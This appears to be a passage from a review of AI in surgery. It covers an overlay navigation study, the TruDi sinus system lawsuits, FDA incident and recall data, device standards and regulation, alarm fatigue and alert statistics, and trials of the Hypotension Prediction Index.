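The fault didn't recur in the five later operations. That alone is weak evidence that it was fixed, since a fault that occurs on one day in five would not appear in the next three days about half the time. The better evidence is that the team found and removed the mechanism behind it.

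By contrast, a check before surgery could not have caught the late overlay in the sixth operation. The surgeons noticed a lag between the two monitors, and the software measured a latency of about 100 ms, the top of the range the team had recorded in testing. Khan and colleagues think the likely cause was prolonged use, since the computer had run through two operations in a row and the second was unusually long. The lag was gone at the next session, after a break in use. A program that tracked latency throughout the day could have warned the team as it rose.

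Most of the wrong outlines involved the carotids, which the model traced inconsistently after the team added them. The outline sometimes covered the wrong tissue, sometimes missed the artery and sometimes changed from frame to frame despite smoothing. In the sixth patient, who had already had two operations, the sella and carotid outlines were both only partly right. In the eighth, the team judged the carotid outline more accurate and consistent than in the previous session. Because each patient's anatomy was different, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from retraining.

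### No complications in six operations

Khan and colleagues report no complications related to the AI. Three patients needed hormone replacement before going home and two needed treatment for low sodium, both in line with the hospital's earlier results. One of the two patients with low sodium had surgery without the system. Reviewers who watched the recordings gave surgical technique an average score of 27.2 out of 30 during the stage when the AI was in use, compared with 28.6 in earlier operations. The two operations without the AI scored 26 and 28, so the system probably did not cause the slightly lower average.

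Six operations are too few to show that a system is safe. If each operation carries a probability p of an AI-related complication, and operations are independent, the chance of seeing none in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After six operations without a complication, the upper limit on the complication rate is 39%, because a system that harmed 39% of patients would still have a 5% chance of harming no one in six operations. An earlier abstract of the study, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, covered six patients, with four deployments and the same two failures. For four operations without a complication, the limit is 53%.

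The real rate is surely far below these limits, which are high because a short run of good results can rule out very little. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, 20 to 30 operations are planned for the next stage. Thirty operations without a complication would lower the limit to 9.5%, and it would take 299 such operations to bring it below 1%.

The calculation also covers only the London team's use of the system as a teaching aid, where a wrong outline had little chance of causing harm. The absence of complications under those conditions is little evidence that a system would be safe if surgeons relied on it to decide where to cut.

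A small study provides more information about errors in the output because they are more common. The team noted wrong or incomplete outlines in at least three of the six operations, which is enough to show that the problem is frequent and to guide fixes. The registry entry lists the output's accuracy, volatility and latency as safety outcomes, along with distraction of the surgeon and disruption of the team.

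### The TruDi sinus navigation system

The best-known reports of harm from surgical AI concern TruDi, a commercial navigation system for nose and sinus operations that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reprints the full text of a Reuters investigation into what followed.

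In the roughly three years TruDi was on sale before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, which the FDA has not confirmed, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

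Two patients had strokes after a carotid artery was allegedly damaged, and both are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon widens a sinus opening with a balloon, in June 2022. She alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid. Donna Fernihough had the same procedure with the same surgeon in May 2023. Acclarent paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024. Fernihough alleges that the company rushed the AI to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it.

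Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and a court order keeps much of the supporting material private. Both cases were still in progress when the investigation appeared.

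The plaintiffs describe a plausible wrong answer, in which the screen showed the instrument in a safe place when it was somewhere else. At least one error of this type occurred in TruDi. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that Acclarent began in September 2023, covering one software version when used with two models of curette, a scraping instrument. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0127-2024* (2023), a copy of the record, gives the reason: the tip's displayed location differed from its real one, which could damage the skull base, impair vision or cause fluid to leak from around the brain.

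However, the recall is weak support for the lawsuits. It concerns curettes, while both patients had balloon procedures, and the stated reason does not mention AI. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Locating the instrument is a different function, which a navigation system could get wrong even without AI. A fault in one part of the software might still affect another, which is in effect what Fernihough alleges, but the public record is not enough to establish whether that happened.

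### What incident reports can and cannot show

Reports rose from 8 in the roughly three years before the change to at least 100 in the roughly four years after it, about a ninefold increase per year. Nobody has published the number of operations, so the rate of reports per operation is unknown. If surgeons had used TruDi 4,000 times before the change and 50,000 times after it, both periods would have had two reports per thousand operations. Reports may also increase because staff hear about a problem and start looking for it, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. However, many incidents may go unreported, so the real rate could be higher than the reports suggest.

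Establishing the cause is even harder. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a device may not have caused a death that occurred while it was in use, and that even if it did, its AI may have played no part. They examined 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. Two were classed as deaths, and in both the report's text indicated that the device was not responsible.

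None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of the reports, mainly a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter. Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

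A manufacturer's review can also change how many reports are counted as device failures. Reuters found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said its own review found that the device had missed only one event, and it attributed some of the other reports to data display problems or user confusion. Outsiders cannot check this because the company declined to explain fully what happened in each case.

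Silent failures are especially likely to be missing from the database. A hospital can report an outline over the wrong tissue only if somebody notices it, and a surgeon who ignores a bad outline has little reason to fill in a form. The form also fits AI poorly. It covers malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but a model that does worse at one hospital because its patients differ from those in the training data may not have malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* adds that regulators' naming systems for devices have no codes for AI, so researchers must pick out the relevant reports largely by hand.

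The reports are still useful as a warning, because several similar accounts of a misplaced instrument tip are good reason for a regulator to investigate. To find the cause, investigators would need records of the video, the model's output, the software version and the timing of each prediction. The London team recorded the operating room, the endoscope video and the overlay, and tracked every version of the model, so they could match each error to the software that produced it.

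### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than an incident report, because the manufacturer or the regulator has accepted that something needs correcting. In the US, a recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 to delayed or lost function. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

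The study's most quoted figure is that 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance. Reuters describes this as about twice the recall rate of comparable devices, but the study's comparison concerns how early the recalls came, so it doesn't show that AI devices are twice as likely to be recalled. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of all AI devices, of which 96.6% had no recall after one year and 91.8% had none after five.

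Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Neither result proves a cause. Large companies, for instance, may sell more units and have better systems for finding faults. The study also could not count software updates that fixed a problem but were not labeled as recalls.

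A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found fewer recalled devices: 43 of 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. It also found a weaker link between missing evidence and recall. Devices with no available information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is consistent with no effect.

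Two other results from this study are more relevant to the operating room. Products that combined software with hardware were recalled more often than software sold alone (12.1% against 2.1%), which is unsurprising, as more can go wrong with them. An overlay system with its own computer, capture card and pedals belongs in this group. The problems most often reported for the recalled devices were problems in use, such as people not operating the device as its maker expected. Of the 31 devices with such reports, 12 had been recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872.

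Few of the devices in either study work on live surgical video. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, radiology accounts for 78% of the AI devices on the US market. A radiologist can usually look at a scan again before anyone acts on it, so the figures for all AI devices may not apply well to systems that surgeons consult during an operation.

### Device standards

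Four international standards deal with the failures described above. They mostly prescribe a process, so the manufacturer must set and justify its own limits for latency and accuracy.

Under the risk management standard ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk and keeps collecting information once the device is on sale. It should consider safer design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings and training. For a frozen overlay, a video path that bypasses the model is a safer design, and a limit on the overlay's age is a protective measure. A line in the manual telling surgeons to watch for frozen outlines is a warning, so it should be considered only after those two.

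IEC 62304 governs how manufacturers develop and maintain software. It sets three safety classes based on the harm a failure could cause, and the most demanding applies where death or serious injury is possible. The manufacturer can consider safeguards outside the software, such as an independent video picture, when it assigns the class. The standard also covers components from other suppliers, including operating systems, and requires the manufacturer to investigate problems and control changes.

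IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for alarms on electrical medical equipment, ranks alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could occur. It also separates alarms about the patient from alarms about the equipment. The loss of an overlay would count as an equipment alarm, probably of low priority if the surgeon can operate safely without the overlay.

IEC 62366-1, a usability standard, requires manufacturers to identify the mistakes users could make, work out which of them could cause harm, and test the finished design with people like its intended users. Testing an overlay could include freezing the outline without warning to see whether surgeons notice. Given the recall data from Ren and colleagues, this kind of testing probably deserves more attention than it usually gets.

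### US and European law

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial in patients. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the manufacturer must show that it is safe and effective in its own right. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports a July 2026 De Novo decision for TESSA, a system for keyhole surgery on joints. TESSA builds a three-dimensional model from the patient's scan and lays it over the live video. Later products may be able to use TESSA for comparison under 510(k).

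Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers run their operations. The FDA also recognises the four standards above, and manufacturers can use them to support an application. A company that wants to keep retraining a model after release can ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan for what it will change and how it will test the changes. The London team retrained its model between operations as part of a study, but a company could not normally do this with a product on sale without such a plan or a new review.

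Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain incidents to the FDA, while individual clinicians can choose whether to report. Babic and colleagues explain that a manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to public health. A manufacturer could therefore have to report a misplaced outline that harmed nobody, but only if the error counts as a malfunction. The manufacturer might argue that it doesn't, because occasional errors are within the device's stated accuracy.

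The FDA has also lost some of the staff who examine such questions. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main technical units were laid off or left in early 2025, former and current employees told Reuters. A spokesperson for the US health department said the FDA holds AI devices to the same standards as any other product.

In the European Union, AI used in surgery already falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to manage risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including automatic logs, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and robustness. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that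 other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

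## Alerts and false alarms

An alert is an output meant to get someone's attention, usually through a sound, a flashing light, a vibration or a spoken message, whereas an overlay is one the surgeon can ignore or switch off. A model that recognises a carotid artery, for example, can outline it or sound a tone when an instrument comes close. A wrong outline does little harm if nobody is looking at it, but a false tone makes someone stop and check. If false tones are frequent, people may respond more slowly to a true alert.

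### The alarms already in the room

Monitors and anaesthesia machines already produce many alarms. For *The wolf is crying in the operating room* (2011), Schmid, Göpfert and colleagues recorded every alarm from both devices during 25 heart operations and filmed the anaesthetists' reactions. They counted 8,975 alarms, or 1.2 a minute, and about 80% led to no change in treatment.

Some of that 80% were valid alarms. An earlier abstract from the same group, *Patient monitor and ventilation workstation alarming patterns during cardiac surgery* (2009), reports a slightly different total of 9,460 alarms and breaks them down further. The team set aside 3,054 technical or constant alarms. Of the other 6,406, 1,954 came from invalid measurements and 937 were valid but needed no response. That left 3,515 relevant alarms, and the anaesthetist reacted to only 1,742 of them. Nearly a quarter of the alarms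 that led to no treatment were therefore relevant. Anaesthetists may have overlooked some of these, or may already have been treating the problem.

*Intra-operative monitoring* (de Man, Greuters and Boer, 2013) reports a median of 20.8 alarms an hour in 38 moderate-risk operations, with a range of 3.7 to 85.6. The rate rose to about one a minute while patients were being put to sleep or waking up. Overall, 64% of the alarms were clinically irrelevant and 5% required immediate intervention.

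*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) is a newer and larger count, covering 562 patients over four weeks in 2019 at a Helsinki women's hospital. The monitors produced 7.4 alarms an hour on weekdays and 12.6 at weekends, when the unit did only emergency operations. Technical problems, such as a detached sensor, caused 71.5% of the alarms. The Helsinki team counted only alarms from patient monitors, while the heart-surgery team also counted those from the anaesthesia machine, so the lower rates don't show that operating rooms have become quieter.

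Software that analyses the monitoring data adds its own alerts. *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* reports that AlertWatch, a display that combines a patient's records and live readings, gave 1.7 alerts an hour. That would add about 8% to the median rate that de Man's team found. About a quarter of the AlertWatch alerts concerned documentation or billing. Only 5% of all its alerts were urgent enough for red scrolling text, a tone or a page, and nearly all of those were for very low blood pressure lasting more than ten minutes.

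### How a good model produces mostly false alerts

The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that are followed by the event they predict. It depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of events for which the model gives an alert. Specificity is the share of uneventful periods in which it gives none. The third is the frequency of the event, f. If a model assesses N periods of surgery, then:

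true alerts = N × f × sensitivity

false alerts = N × (1 − f) × (1 − specificity)

Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives:

positive predictive value = f × sensitivity / [f × sensitivity + (1 − f) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the event occurs in 5% of periods. In 1,000 periods, the model gives an alert for 45 of the 50 events. It also gives a false alert in 95 of the 950 uneventful periods, so only 45 of its 140 alerts, or 32%, are true. Most of the alerts are false because there are 19 uneventful periods for every eventful one.

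A model with a positive predictive value of 90% in a test where half the periods contain an event has a value of only 8% when the event occurs in 1% of periods. Researchers often build balanced tests because testing on rare events at their natural rate would require enormous amounts of video. For example, half of the 75-second clips that *SurgStreamer* uses to compare models contain a requested event. The positive predictive value from such a test is a poor guide to how many alerts will be true in an ordinary operation.

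The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. It often means the share of uneventful periods that produce an alert, which is 10% in the example. *SURGENT* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for care before, during and after surgery, defines it as the share of alerts that are false, which is 68% in the same example.

The burden on staff also depends on how often the model predicts. With a specificity of 90% and events in 5% of periods, a model that predicts every five minutes gives about one false alert an hour. Predicting every 20 seconds raises this to about 17, unless the software merges alerts that have the same cause.

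### Raising the threshold

Raising the alert threshold removes false alerts but can also cause the model to miss events. The number of events missed for each false alert removed depends on how much the model's scores before an event overlap with its scores at other times.

The table continues the example of 1,000 periods with 50 events. It assumes that scores for periods with events and scores for periods without them follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

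| Threshold | Specificity | True alerts | Missed events | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 48 | 2 | 190 | 20% |
| Original | 90% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| Higher | 95% | 41 | 9 | 48 | 46% |
| Highest | 98% | 35 | 15 | 19 | 65% |

Raising the threshold from its original value to the highest one removes 76 false alerts but causes the system to miss ten more events. That may be a good tradeoff for reminders to fetch an instrument, but it would be a very bad one for warnings that an instrument is about to tear an artery.

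*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) uses clinical data to show the benefit of a stricter alert threshold. Its software gives an alert when a patient's care looks unusual compared with past cases. About 25% of the weak alerts were true, compared with 66% of the strongest.

A better model misses fewer events and raises fewer false alarms, because its scores for periods with and without an event overlap less. But if an event occurs in 5% of periods, half the alerts would be false even with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

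Hospitals can also reduce ordinary alarms by requiring a problem to last for some time before the alarm sounds. Jämsä and colleagues estimated that lowering the limit from 90% to 88% oxygen saturation would remove up to 30% of low-oxygen alarms, waiting another ten seconds would remove up to 42%, and doing both would remove up to 55%. These are maximums because some of the readings might have gone on to cross the new limit. Some of the removed alarms could also have been useful.

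### Alarm fatigue

*Medical Alarms* (Burdick, Taber and colleagues, 2023) describes alarm fatigue as desensitisation caused by too many alarms that are invalid or need no action. Staff then respond late or not at all. Fatigue is hard to measure because ignoring a false alarm is often sensible. In Helsinki, staff silenced or acknowledged only 19% of alarms, but 28% of all alarms lasted less than ten seconds, and many of those stopped before anyone needed to act.

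The most direct measurement of response times comes from emergency departments. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. Both times increased as the number of alarms rose. Johansson and colleagues estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would add about 21 seconds for less severe alarms but under one second for severe ones.

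This suggests that staff prioritize the alarms they consider most serious. But it does not prove that the alarms caused the delay, because when a department is crowded, there are more alarms and nurses have less time to answer them. The study also could not tell which alarms were false. In interviews, staff did describe ignoring alarms, and one nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf.

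Much of the other evidence comes from intensive care. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days, and staff acted on 5% of them. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies and found reports of physical and psychological strain, poorer work and risks to patients. Intensive-care nurses often hear alarms from several patients, whereas an anaesthetist usually has one patient during surgery and stays close to the monitor. The size of these effects may therefore be quite different in the operating room.

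Some indirect evidence comes from surgery at a Munich hospital, which in 2016 changed its monitors so that low-blood-pressure alarms sounded earlier, without telling the anaesthetists. Meidert, Hornung and colleagues (2022), in *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?*, compared records from 4,222 patients before and after the change. The share of low readings barely changed, from 6.05% to 5.99%, although slightly fewer patients had any low reading. The researchers suggest that staff may have ignored alarms they took to be false, but the study did not record responses to alarms, so other explanations are possible.

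The US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) warns that false alarms may lead people to distrust later alarms from the same device or similar ones, particularly when they are busy. Clinicians might therefore distrust an accurate AI alert from the start if it sounds like an unreliable monitor. Jämsä and colleagues note that nobody has established exactly how alarm fatigue grows with the number of alarms, so developers have no evidence-based limit to design to.

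### Choosing who gets the alert and how

Sending an alert to only one person reduces interruptions for everyone else. A scrub nurse needs to know that the next stage will require a clip applier, but the anaesthetist probably does not. Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery*, propose headsets that show each person the information relevant to their role and show everyone important changes in the patient's condition. They also warn that people who rearrange their displays must not be able to hide critical information. The proposal still needs testing. A simpler system could send alerts to existing monitors.

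Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, such as a surgeon watching the endoscope picture. Meidert and colleagues cite an experiment in which anaesthetists responded to a sound in about one second and to a visual alarm in about six. In a similar study without alarms, anaesthetists took an average of 61 seconds to notice an abnormal reading on the monitor. But everyone in the room hears a loudspeaker, including people who can do nothing about the problem.

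Quieter alarms may work nearly as well as louder ones. Burdick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people responded to simulated patient crises almost as well when the alarm was 11 decibels below the background noise as when it was 4 decibels above it. They also describe alarms that sound like what they represent, such as a heartbeat for heart rate. Listeners learned these more easily than conventional tones and were better at telling them apart when two played at once.

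Vibration can alert a clinician privately. In early tests of a smartwatch that combined vibration with sound and visual signals, undergraduates responded faster and more accurately and reported less mental effort. But students in a test have fewer competing tasks than an anaesthetist, and a surgeon whose hands are busy may find it hard to respond to a vibrating watch.

An alert should also show how urgent it is. Manufacturers usually do this with different sounds or colours, but people have to be able to tell them apart. For *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System*, Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues (2026) questioned 90 anaesthesia staff in Zurich before their hospital changed its alarm sounds, and 77 of them afterwards. Staff liked the new sounds better but found the priorities no easier to recognise. One suggestion was to show low-priority alerts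 only on a screen. When asked to imagine an operating room without alarm sounds, staff worried about extra work and danger to patients.

Alarms are harder to prioritize when devices work separately. Koomen, Webster and colleagues point out in *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude* that devices in intensive care generate alarms without coordinating or ranking them against each other. An AI system with its own loudspeaker would add to the problem. If it shared a display with the monitor, the software could combine a predicted fall in blood pressure with the ordinary low-pressure alarm that follows, so that staff received a single alert.

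### Repeats and bad moments

Once someone has received an alert, a second one about the same event usually adds nothing. OpenAnesthesia, an educational website, distinguishes latched alarms, which continue until someone dismisses them, from unlatched ones, which stop when the reading returns to normal. A latched alarm is harder to miss, but someone has to dismiss it even if a brief false reading set it off. An unlatched alarm can start and stop repeatedly when a value hovers around the limit.

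*SurgStreamer* avoids most repeated alerts by alerting only when something changes. When an instrument appears and stays in view, the system gives one alert, then no more until the instrument has left and returned. The user can request an alert for the first appearance, every appearance or a particular one, such as the third. The developers count a repeated alert as false when they score the system. Alerting once suits an instrument coming into view, but a dangerous condition that continues may justify a reminder if nobody has responded.

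A correct alert can also arrive at the wrong time. In a major emergency, according to OpenAnesthesia, so many alarms can sound together that people miss one they would otherwise have noticed. In de Man's study, alarms were most frequent at the start and end of anaesthesia, when the anaesthetist is already busy. They were also less useful then, with a positive predictive value of 20% while patients were going to sleep and 11% while they were waking up.

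Software could hold back less urgent alerts until a quieter moment. The maximum wait is the time left before the event minus the time people need to respond. If a nurse needs 20 seconds to fetch an instrument that the surgeon will want in a minute, the reminder can wait up to 40 seconds. A warning about an artery beside a moving instrument cannot wait. Delaying alerts also requires the software to recognise demanding moments, and an error could make a useful warning arrive late.

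### Models that choose when to alert

Many older systems follow fixed rules for giving alerts. SurgStream, the model from Ma and colleagues that keeps a running record of an operation, learns from examples when to give them. After each second of video, it selects one of three states: "silence" (no message), "standby" (a message may soon be due) or "response" (it writes the message).

Training such a model is awkward because silence is correct nearly all the time. Ma and colleagues therefore train the choice of state on a selection of moments, so that the long quiet stretches do not dominate. They also give each alert a window of acceptable times instead of a single correct second. In each round of training, they choose a new target time within the window, using this formula for the delay after it opens:

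delay = −10 × ln[1 − U × (1 − e^(−L/10))]

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, and L is the number of one-second time slots in the window. The formula produces early times more often than late ones. For a reminder with a 60-second window, about half of the targets fall in the first seven seconds.

The benchmark scores two kinds of alert. An alert that a new stage has begun must arrive within 10 seconds of the change. A reminder to prepare for the next stage must arrive during the 60 seconds before it starts. The message must also be correct, and each alert can match only one expected alert. The score, called F1, is calculated as follows:

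F1 = 2 × correct alerts / (expected alerts + alerts given)

Missed alerts and false alerts therefore both lower it. Ma and colleagues compared models that set their own timing with models that the software queried every five seconds. All four versions in the table were trained on the same surgical recordings.

| Model | Timing | Alert score |
|---|---|---|
| SurgStream | Chosen by the model | 16.6% |
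| OneStreamer | Chosen by the model | 14.8% |
| SurgStream | Asked every 5 seconds | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | Asked every 5 seconds | 24.4% |

If SurgStream gave as many alerts as the benchmark expected, a score of 16.6% would mean that about one in six was correct and on time. SurgStream did better when asked at fixed intervals than when it chose its own moments. Adding the training method for timing to the version with the memory system lowered the alert score from 17.6% to 16.6%, although it raised the score for questions that the model can answer only later in the video from 14.5% to 23.1%. Ma and colleagues list response timing among the things they still need to improve.

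Video assistants outside surgery have the same difficulty. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 812 general videos, including some in which the requested event never happened. One system built for live interaction still produced a message in 89.9% of those videos. A version of Qwen3-VL that was prompted every second scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing and 10.9 for staying silent when it should. Randomly deleting some of its messages raised the silence score but lowered the timing score. To improve both, a model has to distinguish the event from things that resemble it.

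*SurgStreamer* scored considerably higher on its own test, with an F1 of 0.598 over 12 complete gallbladder operations. The two scores are not comparable because *SurgStreamer* received exact definitions of the events to look for and reported them after they happened, whereas SurgStream also had to anticipate the next stage.

*SurgStreamer* also reports 0.67 false alerts per hour for each active request, a more useful figure for a hospital. Ten active requests would produce about 13 false alerts during a two-hour operation. The hourly rate comes from operations similar to those in the system's training data. On recordings from three German hospitals, the unmodified system's F1 fell to 0.231. Retraining the part that recognises instruments and stages on local recordings roughly doubled F1 on a separate set of operations, from 0.239 to 0.470.

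## Warning time: the trials of blood-pressure prediction

Warning time is the time between an alert and the event it predicts. It is easy to confuse with latency, the delay between something happening and its appearance on a display. A monitor may compute a prediction in milliseconds, but that speed doesn't help if the patient's blood pressure falls before a treatment can work.

An alert can prevent an event only if:

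warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to give the treatment + time for it to work

Suppose an anaesthetist notices an alert after 10 seconds, takes 30 seconds to work out the likely cause and 20 seconds to inject a drug, and the drug takes another minute to raise the pressure. With this two-minute response, an alert three minutes before the blood pressure becomes too low leaves a minute to spare, while an alert 90 seconds before can only shorten the episode. If the patient needs fluid, which takes several minutes to run in, even three minutes may be too short.

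Most of the evidence on warning time in surgery concerns one product, the Hypotension Prediction Index from the US company Edwards Lifesciences.

### How the index works

The index uses the pressure wave from a tube in an artery or, in some versions, from a cuff on the finger. Software reduces the wave to features, which are numbers that describe its shape, such as how steeply the pressure rises with each heartbeat. According to Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, the developers examined 3,022 single features and about 2.6 million combinations, and kept 23. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, turns these into a probability:

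p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₃x₂₃))

The x values are the features, and the b values are weights the developers fitted to past recordings. The monitor shows the result as a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means hypotension (low blood pressure) is more likely. The company keeps the exact features and weights secret.

Hypotension here means a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure over the whole heartbeat, and anaesthetists already see it on their monitors. Patients who spend time below 65 mmHg during surgery more often have kidney and heart damage afterwards, although this does not prove that the low pressure caused the damage.

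The score updates every 20 seconds. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, describe two alerts. The monitor sounds as soon as the score reaches 85, and a message appears on the screen if the score stays there for 40 seconds, or two consecutive updates. If the score passes 85 just after an update, the first high reading comes almost 20 seconds later and the second another 20 seconds after that. A 40-second wait would take more than a quarter of a two-and-a-half-minute warning time, but it keeps many brief rises in the score from triggering the message.

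Rellum and colleagues analysed recordings from 91 patients in Amsterdam whose anaesthetists could not see the index. Hypotension followed 31% of the instant alerts and 56% of the on-screen messages, so a score of 85 on the index does not mean an 85% chance of hypotension. Correct instant alerts came an average of 2.4 minutes before the hypotension, and correct messages came 2.6 minutes before.

Warning times in intensive care are a little longer. *Performance of a machine-learning algorithm to predict hypotension in mechanically ventilated patients* reports a median of 3.9 minutes in 41 patients with COVID-19, using a threshold of 90. In a thesis on intensive-care data, Ligtenberg (2021) found a median of 3.3 minutes.

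All these figures are well below the 5, 10 and 15 minutes in most studies of the index's accuracy. Rellum and colleagues explain that the developers trained the model on waves recorded at those times before hypotension. The signs of a coming fall build gradually, so the score may not reach 85 until much later.

### The 2020 pilot and the trials that followed

The first large test in patients was disappointing. *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension* (2020) reports a pilot trial of 214 adults having moderate- or high-risk operations other than heart surgery. According to the trial's protocol, *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*, monitors calculated the index for every patient but showed it to the anaesthetist in only one of two randomly assigned groups. In that group, a score above 85 triggered an alert, and a flowchart suggested fluid,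 a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels), a drug to strengthen the heartbeat, or watching and waiting.

The trial measured hypotension as a time-weighted average:

time-weighted average = (mmHg below 65 × minutes spent there) / length of the operation in minutes

The trial measured hypotension as the depth of blood pressure below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation. The median was 0.14 mmHg both with and without the index. A patient who spends 7 minutes at 60 mmHg during a four-hour operation has a similar average, about 0.15 mmHg (5 × 7 / 240). The 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from −0.03 to 0.04 mmHg, so a large benefit in these patients is unlikely. Half of the alerts led to no treatment.

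Several smaller trials did find less hypotension. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* compared the index with standard care in 2021, again in moderate- and high-risk surgery. In 2024, *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* reported a trial in patients whose operations lasted a median of more than eight hours. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reported a trial in caesarean sections in 2026.

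| Trial | Patients analysed | Median hypotension with the index | Median hypotension without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2020 | 214 | 0.14 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Moderate- and high-risk surgery, 2021 | 99 | 0.16 mmHg | 0.50 mmHg |
| Long operations, 2024 | 60 | 0.02 mmHg | 0.37 mmHg |
| Caesarean sections, 2026 | 96 | 0.24 mmHg | 1.67 mmHg |

The last column varies far more than the one before it. Patients given ordinary care in the pilot had about as little hypotension as patients given index-guided care in the 2021 trial, so there was less hypotension for the index to prevent.

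The comparison groups also make the index's predictions look more useful than they might be. In the 2024 trial, anaesthetists treated patients in the index group when the score passed 85, but treated the others only once their pressure fell below 65 mmHg. Since the second group had to become hypotensive before treatment, almost any earlier trigger would have done better. In the caesarean trial, the index group had a finger cuff while the comparison group had ordinary non-invasive monitoring, so some of the benefit may have come from better monitoring.

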